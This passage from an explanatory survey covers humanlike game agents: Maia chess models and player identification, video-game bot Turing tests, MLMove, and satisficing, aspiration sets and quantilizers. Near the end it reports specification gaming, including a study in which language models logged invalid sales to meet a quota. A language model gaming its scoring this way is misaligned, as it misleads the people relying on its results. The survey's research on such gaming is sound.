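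| 2,157 high-ranked players | After the first 15 moves | 31% | 4% |

These results are for players the network had not seen in training. The baseline is almost as good on whole games because people repeat the same openings. The 86 percent result is more impressive because most positions after move 15 are new.

The method identified 92.6 percent of players rated close to 1900. That figure is higher partly because there were fewer candidates. But ratings this similar could hardly have helped, so differences in strength don't explain the method's accuracy. It did much worse on high-ranked players, perhaps because it had learned only from players rated between 1000 and 2000, or because strong players agree more often on the best move.

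### Training a model on one person

In the 2022 paper, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built a separate model for each of 400 players. They started from Maia 1900 and continued training it on each player's blitz games, a process called fine-tuning. Starting instead from the Maia model nearest the player's rating made little difference. The table compares the fine-tuned models with those nearest Maia models, leaving out the first ten half-moves of each game.

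| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the model memorized details of too small a sample. With more games, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on average. The personal models predicted other players' moves less accurately than Maia did, so the gain did not come from a general improvement in prediction.

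The personal models can also identify who played a set of games, by checking which model predicts the most moves. With 100 whole games, this method picked the right player from among 400 in 98 percent of cases. Its accuracy fell to 55 percent when the first 30 half-moves were left out, while the vector method reached 95 percent on the same task.

A small advantage in accuracy is enough to identify a player because it adds up over many moves. If a player's own model predicts 55 percent of their moves and someone else's predicts 50 percent, the expected totals over 30 moves are 16.5 and 15, and chance can easily reverse the order. Over 3,000 moves they are 1,650 and 1,500, while chance typically shifts each total by only about 27. A person who plays a single game against the player's model would see one or two more characteristic moves than in a game against Maia, and might not notice the difference.

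Mistakes distinguished players as well as good moves did, and the models identified 98.9 percent of players from their blunders alone. This could help with teaching, because if a player's own model predicts a mistake to which Maia assigns a low probability, the mistake is probably a personal habit that other players of that level have learned to avoid.

### Maia4All: starting from similar players

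Fewer than 1 percent of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of games needed to imitate a player to about 20 with Maia4All. It builds on Maia-2 but uses embeddings for individual players instead of one for each rating band.

1. The researchers choose prototype players with long game histories, equally many from each rating band. They give each one an embedding and fine-tune the whole model on their games, so that it learns to respond to differences between individuals.
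2. For a new player, a second network estimates which prototypes play most similarly. A weighted average of those prototypes' embeddings becomes the new player's starting embedding.
3. Training then adjusts only that embedding to the new player's games and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

With 20 games per player, Maia4All matched 53.2 percent of moves, compared with 51.5 percent for Maia-2 and 51.9 percent for Maia-2 adapted directly to the same games. Starting the new embedding from the player's rating instead of from prototypes gave 52.5 percent, so both the prototype training and the matching helped. The gain of 1.8 points is about the same as the earlier method's gain with 5,000 games, although the base models and test positions differ.

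The matching network can also identify players from about 20 games, picking the right one of 1,100 prototype players 89 percent of the time. But when Tang and colleagues plotted the starting embeddings of new players, the embeddings fell roughly along a line from weak to strong. An embedding of this kind therefore describes a player's strength as well as their style.

### Matilda: a correction on top of the rating

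*Matilda* tries to keep the two apart by leaving strength to a model that already receives the player's rating. Its base is the 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, from Monroe and colleagues, which stays frozen throughout. For each position:

1. Maia-3 proposes its 16 most probable moves, which include the move the human played in more than 99.6 percent of cases.
2. Where engine analysis is available, Stockfish evaluates those 16 moves and no others.
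3. A small transformer compares the moves and produces a correction δ for each. It can also take in a style vector of 32 numbers for the player.
4. The final probability of a move is proportional to Maia-3's probability × exp(δ).

If Maia-3 gives one move 60 percent and another 30 percent, a correction of 0.5 to the second multiplies its weight by 1.65. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 50 and 41 percent. The formula has the same form as piKL's, but Matilda learns δ from human games, whereas piKL uses a move's value divided by λ. Before training, every correction is zero, so Matilda's predictions are identical to Maia-3's. The style vectors are trained last, with everything else frozen, so their contribution is easy to measure.

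The test used 1.56 million moves by players rated above 2500. Bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules were removed first because they made up 76 to 98 percent of the raw data at ratings above 3000. The table shows how much each part reduced the average −log p penalty.

| Player's rating | Reduction without style vector | Further reduction from style vector | Accuracy, Maia-3 to full Matilda |
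|---|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 62.4% to 62.5% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 0.5% | 60.8% to 62.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 1.5% | 59.8% to 64.1% |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | 1.1% | 61.1% to 68.4% |
| All above 2500 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 62.0% to 62.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from search. A version trained on the same games without Stockfish's evaluations improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5 percent. The jump at 2800 is partly an artifact, because Matilda had no engine analysis of blitz games below that rating, and the table doesn't show whether search would also help at 2600. Search also makes some predictions worse. Above 2800, Matilda predicted players much better than Maia-3 when they chose Stockfish's top move, but 3.8 percent worse when they chose something else.

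Style adds little by comparison. For players rated above 2500, the style vector left accuracy unchanged at 62.8 percent and only shifted probability among reasonable moves. Of the players with at least 100 test moves, 61.5 percent were easier to predict with their own vector than with a generic one. For Carlsen, Matilda reduced the penalty by 6.2 percent without a style vector and 9.6 percent with one, but that result is based on 373 moves. For two of the other five grandmasters examined, the personal vector made the predictions slightly worse.

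### Does the correction contain strength?

*Matilda* tests how well style is separated from skill by using a linear formula to predict each player's rating from their style vector. If the vectors contained only style, the prediction should fail. The formula explained 12 percent of the variation in ratings among club players (a correlation of about 0.35) and 16 percent among players above 2500 (about 0.40), so the separation is substantial but incomplete. A linear formula would also miss any nonlinear relationship.

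The separation of style from skill is least reliable for the strongest players, where the style vectors seem to help most. Maia-3 was trained on few games by players above 2600 and can't distinguish their skill levels well, so a style vector can improve predictions there by indicating how strong the player is. The paper acknowledges that its gains at grandmaster level reflect a mix of style and skill.

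Studying club players avoids that problem. The researcher fitted new vectors for 3,922 players rated 1000 to 2500, keeping the rest of the system frozen. The new vectors reduced the penalty by 1.1 percent on average and by 1.4 percent for the weakest players. *Matilda* attributes this trend to the wider range of moves that weaker players might reasonably consider.

Much of the 1.1 percent may instead be a correction that suits club players in general, which would leave only a few tenths of a percent for individual style. For players it had never seen, the system could start from the average vector of players in the same 250-point rating band. That average contains nothing specific to the new player, yet it reduced the penalty by 0.8 percent before any fitting. With these starting averages, the vectors also explained more of the variation in rating, 48 percent. Starting from zero kept that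 share low, but the system then needed about 60 moves, or two games, before a personal vector helped.

The paper repeats its experiment in Go, using KataGo's human-imitation network as the base and KataGo's search for the evaluations. Search made almost no difference for strong amateurs but reduced the penalty by 1.8 percent for professionals in 2014–15 and 2.2 percent for professionals in 2025. The earlier games mostly predate strong Go programs, so the benefit can't come only from professionals memorizing engine moves. The Go version had no style vectors, so its results support the use of search but aren't evidence about style.

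### Models of champions

Two other projects in 2026 modeled famous players. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small language model on the games of each of ten leading grandmasters. Nine of the ten models assigned the highest probability to their own grandmaster's games. On average, a model matched 48.3 percent of its own grandmaster's moves, while the models of the other nine matched 46.6 percent of the same moves. Since all ten are elite players, differences in strength are unlikely to explain the gap.

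These models imitate a player's preferences but not the player's skill. They scored only 58 to 66 percent against Stockfish's lowest skill level and lost some games by making illegal moves. Playing them would therefore teach someone little about what it is like to face a grandmaster.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 twentieth-century champions. Personal embeddings raised move-prediction accuracy only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent, and adding tree search reduced it to 26.3 percent. But search brought the models' overall mix of moves closer to the champions', reducing the difference from 0.141 to 0.101 on a measure where 0 means the mixes are identical.

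This is weak evidence of imitation. The measure doesn't show whether the model makes the right kind of move in the right position, and Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may just smooth out the distribution. The two most similar champions in the study were also 0.101 apart, while two samples of the same champion's games were never more than 0.069 apart. So the average model is no closer to its champion than some other champion might be.

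### An evolved "personality"

*Personality Requires Struggle* (Resendez Prado, 2026) studied style without imitating any player. Eight small networks, one labeled Personality, adjusted the output of a move predictor. An evolutionary algorithm kept the higher-scoring half of each generation and varied it to produce the next. The score depended mostly on agreement with the predictor and partly on winning against Maia-2 set to a rating of 1100.

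In this study, "personality" means a stable difference between separate runs in how often the evolved agent agrees with the predictor. Differences between runs accounted for 81 percent of the variation in agreement when the networks could also learn during a game, and 92 percent when they could not. Some of that stability may come from the algorithm itself, which always preserved the best agent. In one run, the same agent was preserved for 48 generations. Two agents chose different moves in 62 percent of the test positions, but there were only eight. The two also differed in strength, so the experiment shows that similar training can produce distinct players, but it doesn't separate their style from their skill.

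### Style or just openings?

A model can appear to capture someone's style by learning which openings they play. Even after McIlroy-Young and colleagues removed the first 15 moves, the vectors of strong players clustered by their preferred first move, since an opening shapes the position long afterward. When they split a player's games with White into king's pawn and queen's pawn openings, the vectors for the two halves were on average as far apart as those of two different people. In *Matilda*, too, the style vector helped most in the first ten half-moves.

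Personal models keep their advantage after the opening, which is the best evidence that they do more than memorize a player's openings. In the fine-tuning study, only 0.02 percent of positions at half-move 30 had appeared in a player's training games, and the personal models still predicted moves better than Maia. Frisoni and colleagues found the same in middlegames and endgames, and conclude that memorized openings can't explain their result. That rules out memorized moves, but players may still be recognizable by the types of position their openings lead to. Comparing players only in games with the same opening would be a stricter test.

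How much a player's openings matter depends on what the model is for. Someone practicing for a match against a rival wants the model to play the rival's openings, but openings are a distraction for a coach looking for a player's habits of thought.

### Consent and impersonation

A model of a named person can be used against that person or in their place. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) examines several cases from chess, including one in which a player could practice against a model of an upcoming opponent, take back moves, and have an engine search for weaknesses. Competitors already study one another's published games, and the paper leaves open whether practicing against a model works better. If it does, players without access to such a model would be at a disadvantage.

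An organizer could also enter a model of Carlsen in a tournament he had declined to join. Champions can charge tens of thousands of dollars for a game, so a convincing substitute might cost them income. It might also harm their reputation. For example, people might think less of Bobby Fischer if a model of him lost a simulation of the 1975 title match he forfeited. McIlroy-Young and colleagues argue that the risk to reputation can grow as models improve, because people are more likely to blame a crude model's mistakes on the model.

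Recognizing players raises a privacy problem because it could link an anonymous account to its owner. The researchers used public games but removed usernames, and they suggest that players can make themselves harder to recognize by using different openings on each account. They also note that a personal model could help cheaters avoid detection, though it would not play better than an ordinary engine.

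Consent is less of a problem when people model themselves. A coach could let many students practice against a model of the coach's play and charge less for it than for a real game. The students would still need to know whether they were playing the coach or the model.

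## Video-game bots judged by human observers

Researchers who want humanlike bots (computer-controlled players) for three-dimensional games ask people whether a player seems human. In chess, researchers can compare a model with people move by move because each position has a limited number of legal moves. In a three-dimensional game, a player steers, aims and changes speed many times a second, and two people crossing the same room seldom take the same path. A bot could therefore match none of the recorded human movements and still look like a person.

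### The BotPrize

*A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) adapts Alan Turing's proposed test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In Hingston's version, a judge, another person and a bot play a shooting game, Unreal Tournament 2004, and the judge tries to tell which of the other two is human. The other person tries to win and has no reason to help the judge. Hingston does not claim that a bot that passes is intelligent. The aim was to avoid bots that play at a superhuman level and bots so predictable that players can exploit them.

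Hingston reports that Laird and Duchi had eight judges watch recordings of people and bots playing the shooting game Quake. Decision time and aiming skill affected how human a bot seemed, but aggressiveness and the number of tactics did not. The data varied too much for firm conclusions. The judges correctly identified 16 of 18 humans but only 27 of 48 bots.

Hingston turned the test into an annual contest, the BotPrize, in 2008. By 2012, both humans and bots carried a "judging gun" alongside the ordinary weapons and used it to tag opponents as human or bot. A bot's humanness rating was the share of human judges' tags that marked it as human, and a bot needed a rating above 50 percent to win the grand prize. No bot won it in the first four years, but two did in 2012.

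One was UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin. *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes how it learned to fight through an evolutionary algorithm that favored networks that dealt damage, avoided damage and did not run into walls. Evolving a bot this way tends to produce perfect aim, so the designers made UT^2 less accurate at long range and when moving fast. To explore a level or get unstuck, it replayed paths that people had taken through the level. It also chased particular opponents even when that was unwise. Schrum explained in UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012) that people do the same when they have a grudge.

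The other winner was Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot. According to *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, by Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, it usually followed rules for moving, aiming and shooting. When it met a player who was not attacking it, it could record that player's aim, movements, jumps and crouches and play them back after a delay about as long as a human reaction. A judge who stops fighting to test another player may well jump or crouch and watch for a response, and MirrorBot would respond by doing the same. In *MirrorBot*, Polceanu argues that the copying made the bot seem more human. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) had asked whether simple tricks and deceptions might work better than artificial intelligence. MirrorBot's result suggests that such tricks can work at least as well.

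Judges rated MirrorBot human 52.2 percent of the time and UT^2 51.9 percent, while the human players averaged only 40 percent, according to UT Austin News. These ratings rest on too few judgments to show that the bots were more humanlike than people. Schrum and colleagues report 23 judgments of MirrorBot and 27 of UT^2, which works out to 12 and 14 "human" tags. With one fewer, either bot would have missed the prize. A bot that judges took for human 40 percent of the time, like the average person, would still have about a 15 percent chance of getting 14 or more "human" tags out of 27.

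The 50 percent threshold also means little when judges tend to answer "bot." The contest had about as many people as bots, yet the six bots averaged 34 percent and the humans scored not much higher. If judges call most people bots, a bot that plays exactly like an ordinary person can still fail.

The 2014 contest gave equal weight to two ratings, one from people playing in the match and one from people watching video of it.

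| Player | Rating by players | Rating by video viewers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 17% | 82% | 49.7% |
| MirrorBot, unchanged since 2012 | 20% | 73% | 46.7% |
| Average of four humans | 17% | 68% | 42% |
| Average of six bots | 13% | 64% | 38% |

None of the four humans reached 50 percent. Polceanu and colleagues therefore argue that a bot's rating should be compared with the ratings of people in the same conditions. As the makers of the two best bots, they had an interest in dropping the threshold, but the human scores support their argument. On a low-gravity map, even people looked like bots, because everyone spent most of the time gliding through the air. Judges who played in the match rated MirrorBot and another bot as more human than any person, while judges who only watched rated one of the humans highest.

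### The Navigation Turing Test

A shooting match mixes aiming, tactics and movement, so a designer can't tell from a bot's low rating what to fix. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) tested movement alone. In a commercial game with fighting switched off, people and agents traveled across a large map to one of 16 destinations. Judges watched two videos side by side and chose the one more likely to show a human.

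The researchers trained two agents by reinforcement learning. Both earned rewards for approaching and reaching the goal, and penalties for falling off the map and for each step. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing how far away its surroundings were. The researchers expected this image to make it more humanlike.

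Judges could tell the hybrid agent from a human more easily than the symbolic agent. One group of 30 judges picked the human over the hybrid 84 percent of the time, and a second group of 30 picked the human over the symbolic agent 77 percent of the time. Yet when the judges compared the two agents directly, they more often called the hybrid humanlike, 78 percent of the time in the first group and 62 percent in the second. Devlin and colleagues suggest that the judgments may depend on what else a judge has seen. Video length may also matter. In a later repetition of the experiment, clips of the symbolic agent averaged 8 seconds and clips of the hybrid 15, so judges had less time to notice anything wrong with the symbolic agent.

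Collecting human judgments after every change to an agent is slow, so Devlin and colleagues also trained six automatic classifiers to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of agents. The two best used only the player's coordinates and classified 85 percent of new recordings correctly. For every pair containing a human, most judges had correctly identified the human, so these classifiers also agreed well with people. They performed poorly at predicting which of two agents people would find more humanlike, because the training labels marked both simply as "agent" and didn't indicate how humanlike each one was.

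A designer needs that information to improve a bot. Devlin and colleagues also advise against using the classifiers as a reward, because an agent could learn to exploit the classifiers' weaknesses, much as GT Sophy found collisions that its handwritten rules did not penalize.

### Shaping an agent's rewards to pass

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, watched recordings of the two agents and found three habits that might have given them away as bots: they swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. The researchers added a penalty for each habit to the hybrid agent's reward and let the agent turn by six angles in each direction instead of three, so that it could steer more smoothly. The new agent reached its goal in about 12 seconds, as the older ones did, so a difference in skill can't explain how people judged it.

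Judges recruited online each compared six pairs of videos. Their median accuracy was 83 percent for each of the older agents and 50 percent, the same as guessing, for the new one. Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95 percent confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50 percent.

That standard is lenient because each judge saw only six pairs, so the median moves in large steps. If each of the 92 judges who assessed the new agent had a 60 percent chance of spotting the person in each pair, the agent would still usually pass. The new agent did better than the standard requires, because both ends of its interval were at 50 percent. But all 92 judges saw the same six pairs, so the interval accounts for differences between judges but not between clips. With six different pairs, the judges might have spotted the person more often.

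The judges could not tell how accurate their judgments were. They rated their certainty from 1 (extremely certain) to 5 (extremely uncertain), and the median rating was 2.17 both for the symbolic agent, which they usually detected, and for the new agent, which they did not usually detect. Experience with video games made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

Judges also explained each choice, and Milani and colleagues sorted 395 explanations by the cues they mentioned. Smoothness came up most often, followed by whether the player seemed to have a goal and responded to the surroundings. Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022) had already studied hundreds of judgments of an agent that passed a similar test, in *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*.

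The more accurate judges tended to treat smooth movement as a sign of a person, while the less accurate ones more often treated it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move perfectly. Either belief is a stereotype that helps only while bots fit it. Jerky movement was a good clue to the older agents, but the researchers removed it by changing the reward. An agent can therefore pass the test without moving as people do, as long as it no longer has the faults that judges look for.

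The judges interpreted the survey question differently. It asked which video looked more like how a human would move in the real world, and one judge rejected a clip because the jump would have hurt a real person. Another took a brief bump into a wall as a sign that a distracted person was playing, although the designers had penalized such bumps to make the agent seem more human. Of the 53 explanations Milani and colleagues checked, 11 were clearly about playing a game, 2 were clearly about the real world, and 40 could have been about either.

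### MLMove: learning movement from professionals

Removing visible faults one at a time is harder when several players have to coordinate. Durst, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players*, used imitation learning instead. Their bot, MLMove, plays a practice mode of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive in which up to four attackers have 40 seconds to defuse a bomb guarded by up to three defenders. The researchers trained it on 98 hours of professional play on a single map and kept another 25 hours for testing.

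MLMove uses a small transformer with 5.4 million parameters. Eight times a second, the transformer does the following:

1. It receives one token per player, containing the player's position, team and whether they are alive, along with the bomb's location and the time left.
2. It relates the players to one another through attention, ignoring those who have been eliminated.
3. For each player, it gives a probability to each of 97 movement commands. These combine 16 directions, three speeds and the choice of jumping or not, plus standing still.

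Handwritten rules turn the chosen commands into key presses and control aiming and shooting. They run at every game update, 128 times a second. The transformer takes about 8 milliseconds on a single processor core to calculate the commands for all the players. It runs once every 16 game updates, so it averages half a millisecond per update, which is fast enough for a commercial game. Earlier imitation-based bots for such games needed hundreds of times more computation.

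Giving MLMove earlier positions made its play less humanlike. Players mostly keep doing what they were doing an eighth of a second ago, so the model learned to repeat its previous movements instead of reacting. In chess, by contrast, information about earlier moves made Maia-3's predictions more accurate.

Fifteen people, from novices to players of the highest rank, watched four versions of each of eight rounds, one with the original humans and three with teams of bots. They ranked the versions by how well the movement matched what they expected of people. The humans came first, MLMove second, a bot that a skilled player had spent months programming third, and the game's own bots last. The differences were statistically significant. Durst and colleagues report that MLMove's rating was 16 to 59 percent higher than those of the other bots, but these percentages mean little because only differences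 between ratings are meaningful in the Elo-like system they used.

The researchers also compared human rounds with 1,430 rounds of each bot playing against itself. The table shows the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to shift, and how far, to match another. A lower number means the bot's play was closer to human play.

| What was compared | MLMove | Expert-programmed bot | Game's own bot |
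|---|---|---|---|
| Players' positions on the map | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Positions from which players scored kills | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players survived | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

These figures mostly agree with the human rankings. The two exceptions involve the game's own bot, which people found least humanlike. Its survival time was the closest of the three to that of human players, and its shots per kill were closer to theirs than the expert-programmed bot's were. MLMove's players stayed alive too long, which the researchers attribute to a cautious strategy that professionals use in full matches but not in the rounds used for comparison.

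Expert viewers noticed that MLMove's players sometimes worked together, for example by shooting an enemy who was busy fighting a teammate. They also saw players jitter back and forth and recheck areas they had already cleared. The rechecking may occur because the model isn't given earlier positions and so has no record of where its players have looked.

### Watching, playing and enjoying

The people who ranked MLMove watched from above and could see players through walls. That view is good for judging teamwork, but players don't have it during a match, so Durst and colleagues also had experts play with and against the bots. The experts found the game's own bots the least humanlike, but the study was inconclusive because they were too absorbed in the game to watch how others moved. Some of the faults that viewers notice may therefore matter little to players.

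A player can also find faults that a viewer can't, by blocking a bot's path or provoking it to see how it reacts. The navigation videos contained no other players, so an agent could pass without having to respond to anyone. However, Milani and colleagues point out that when people judge during play, judging becomes part of the game, and some people focus on it and neglect playing, or the reverse. The BotPrize's design created this problem by having players fight and judge at the same time.

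The navigation and MLMove studies did not measure enjoyment, so they don't show whether humanlike bots are more fun to play against. Hingston reports an earlier experiment with Soni in which people found bots trained on recordings of human play both more humanlike and more fun than ordinary scripted bots. But the two kinds of bot may have differed in other ways, such as how predictable they were, so the experiment doesn't establish that people enjoyed the trained bots more because they seemed human. Allie's survey, whose players knew they faced a bot, doesn't establish this either. Some human habits, such as UT^2's grudges against individual players, may even make a bot less fun to play against while making it more convincing.

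Milani and colleagues suggest building several bots that match different beliefs about human behavior and letting players choose among them. A player who thinks people move smoothly would get a bot that moves smoothly, whether or not people really do.

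## What these agents maximize instead of winning

Most agents built to be good opponents still maximize something. Their designers replaced winning with another quantity or combined it with one.

| Agent or system | What it maximizes |
|---|---|
| Maia, MLMove | The probability that the model gives to what people did |
| Diplodocus | Expected result, minus a penalty for departing from human play |
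| Minibal, near version | Closeness to a level game |
| GT Sophy | Progress and ground gained on rivals, minus penalties for contact and leaving the course |
| Electronic Arts' difficulty system | The expected number of rounds a person will play |

Maia and MLMove maximize an objective only in training and don't choose actions during a game to influence how it goes. The other systems in the table choose actions for their effects, so they can find unintended ways to maximize their objectives. GT Sophy learned to ram cars in ways its handwritten rules did not penalize, and a system rewarded for playing time can earn more reward by making the last level too hard.

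Each of these quantities is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples of specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on a proxy but fails at the real task. One agent, trained to score points in the racing game CoastRunners, went around in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved to move fast grew large legs and fell over.

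### Changing the goal or limiting the pursuit

A designer who finds a fault in a proxy can correct the proxy, as GT Sophy's developers did with each new collision penalty, or keep it and limit how hard the agent pursues it. Stockfish's skill levels and AlphaDDA's shortened searches do the latter, since both programs still rate moves by who will win.

The KL penalty in piKL both changes the agent's objective and limits its pursuit of reward. The agent maximizes reward minus the penalty, so even with perfect estimates and unlimited computing time, it would stay near the human policy.

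Satisficing, aspiration sets and quantilizers all build a limit into the rule for choosing an action. None was designed for games, but each can be applied to a list of legal moves.

### Satisficing

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for an outcome that is good enough. The standard for good enough is called the aspiration level. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment once they find one that will do.

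Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, turn this into a rule for an agent that must learn which of several options pays off. For each option, the agent calculates

n × (E − R)

where n is how often it has tried the option, E is the average reward so far and R is the aspiration level. It then takes the option with the highest result. Suppose one option has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and another 0.6 over two. If R is 0.7, neither is good enough. The results are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent explores the option it has tried less. If R is 0.3, both are good enough. The results are 0.7 and 0.6, so it stays with the familiar option even though the other has paid better.

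Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that this agent eventually settles on a good-enough option if there is one. They also point out that satisficing is the same as maximizing when R lies between the values of the best and second-best options, because only the best option qualifies.

If no option meets the agent's aspiration level, the agent never settles on one. Shinriki and colleagues simulated a choice among eight options with the aspiration level at 1.0, which requires a reward on every try. The agent's losses relative to the best option kept growing at a steady rate. Letting the agent lower its aspiration level in response to the evidence greatly reduced these losses. An opponent that aims for an even game may likewise have no move that achieves this against a much stronger player. In that case, Minibal picks its best available move, as an ordinary engine would.

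An unreachable target can also lead an agent to cheat. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action would score well. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. This was one of the three settings where models exploited the scoring most often.

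Every leading model tested, mostly from 2025, exploited the scoring at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks had raised the rate of exploitation by 32 to 170 percent. Telling models not to exploit a setting, or letting them give up on the task, lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero. The sales task tests how models behave when they are short of a target, but not whether they would stop selling after reaching it.

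### Aspiration sets

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, replace Simon's single threshold with a region, the aspiration set. The user chooses one or more metrics, and the agent adds up each one over the whole task. The aspiration set contains every combination of expected totals that the user would accept. It must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. For a shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each, the set contains every mix of apples and oranges that adds up to ten and costs at most ten euros, and spending eight euros is no better than spending nine.

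With a single metric, the set is an interval, and the agent keeps its expected total inside it as follows:

1. Working backward from the end of the task, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that it could still reach from each state and after each action.
2. It picks a candidate action by any rule the designer likes. It then shifts its target interval into the range that this action leaves reachable, and shrinks the interval if it doesn't fit.
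3. If the shifted interval is too high, it also picks a counteracting action on the low side, or the reverse. It draws one of the two at random, with probabilities that bring the average back inside the original interval and favor the candidate as much as possible.
4. It acts, observes what happened and moves the interval to the same relative position in the range that is now reachable. Then it returns to step 2.

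Suppose the metric is the chance of winning. After its move, the agent can still reach anything from 20 to 80 percent, and it targets the midpoint, 50. The opponent is equally likely to reply well, which shifts the range to 10 to 70 percent, or badly, which shifts it to 30 to 90. The agent then targets the new midpoint, either 40 or 60 percent. These average 50, so the expected total still matches the original target.

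This could be a better opponent than Minibal, which tries to level the game again on every move. A person would keep part of the advantage gained by a good reply and would be worse off after a blunder. But the agent would need to know how likely each reply is, which a model like Maia could estimate. It would also need the reachable ranges, and chess has far too many positions to calculate them by working backward from the end. Dima and colleagues expect that an agent could learn the ranges approximately, and report promising early experiments with a single metric. Their other experiments measured how much computation part of the method needs in randomly generated decision trees, so the method has not been tested against people.

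### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-rated fraction of the actions a base policy would take. The base policy can be a model of what people do. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then divides their probabilities by q, so that they sum to one, and draws an action from the result. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it.

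Dividing by q means that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so the average harm that the utility leaves out also grows by at most that factor. A 10 percent quantilizer based on human behavior causes at most 10 times as much unmeasured harm on average as that behavior does, and a 1 percent quantilizer at most 100 times as much. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy that offers such a guarantee. According to a comment on *explained simply quantilizers*, the condition is that all the designer knows about the true harm is that the base policy keeps it within bounds on average.

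MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the base policy and do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that their departures from human play can compound over a long game. A 20 percent quantilizer can play any one move up to 5 times as often as people do. Over 35 moves, it can play a particular sequence up to 5^35 times as often (about 3 × 10^24), a limit too loose to be useful. A designer could avoid this by ranking whole games or whole policies instead of single moves.

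### One position, seven rules

Suppose people in some position play four moves with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent. An engine estimates their win chances at 52, 60, 40 and 90 percent, respectively. The fourth move is a strong one that few people find. The last column of the table assumes that the engine is wrong about this move and its true win chance is 10 percent.

| Rule | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Average win chance | If move 4 is really a blunder |
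|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the win chance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Imitate, drawing at random | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Imitate, most probable move | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 15% | 19% | 1% | 65% | 78.0% | 26.2% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 46% | 33% | 11% | 10% | 57.1% | 49.1% |
| 20 percent quantilizer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 67.5% | 47.5% |
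| Aim for an even game | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The quantilizer starts with the fourth move, which has the highest win chance and contributes 5 percentage points of human probability. The other 15 points needed to reach 20 come from the second move. Dividing each contribution by 0.2 gives a 25 percent chance of playing the fourth move and a 75 percent chance of playing the second.

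Maia's rule and the even-game rule pick the same move for different reasons. If that move instead gave an 80 percent chance of winning, Maia would still play it because people do, but an agent aiming for an even game would not.

When the engine is wrong about the fourth move, imitation loses 4 percentage points and the quantilizer loses 20, which is five times as much and the most the guarantee allows. The KL policy with λ = 0.1 loses 52 points, 13 times as much as imitation. A KL penalty puts no fixed limit on how much more often the agent plays a move than imitation does, because the probability keeps rising with the estimated value. If the engine rated the fourth move at 99 percent instead of 90, the KL policy would play it 82 percent of the time instead of 65. The quantilizer would still play it 25 percent of the time, because the ranking of the moves would be the same.

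The quantilizer is less suitable for humanlike play. It never plays the first move, which half of all people choose, and it would likewise exclude a popular mistake. The KL policy with λ = 0.5 stays much closer to the human frequencies.

An aspiration set can produce odder play than any rule in the table. With a target interval of 45 to 55 percent, an agent that freely chose the fourth move would balance it with the third, playing the brilliant move 30 percent of the time and the worst one 70 percent, for an average of 55. The expected total is acceptable, but a human opponent would face either very strong or very weak play. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that reduce the variance of the total or that stay close to a policy learned from people.

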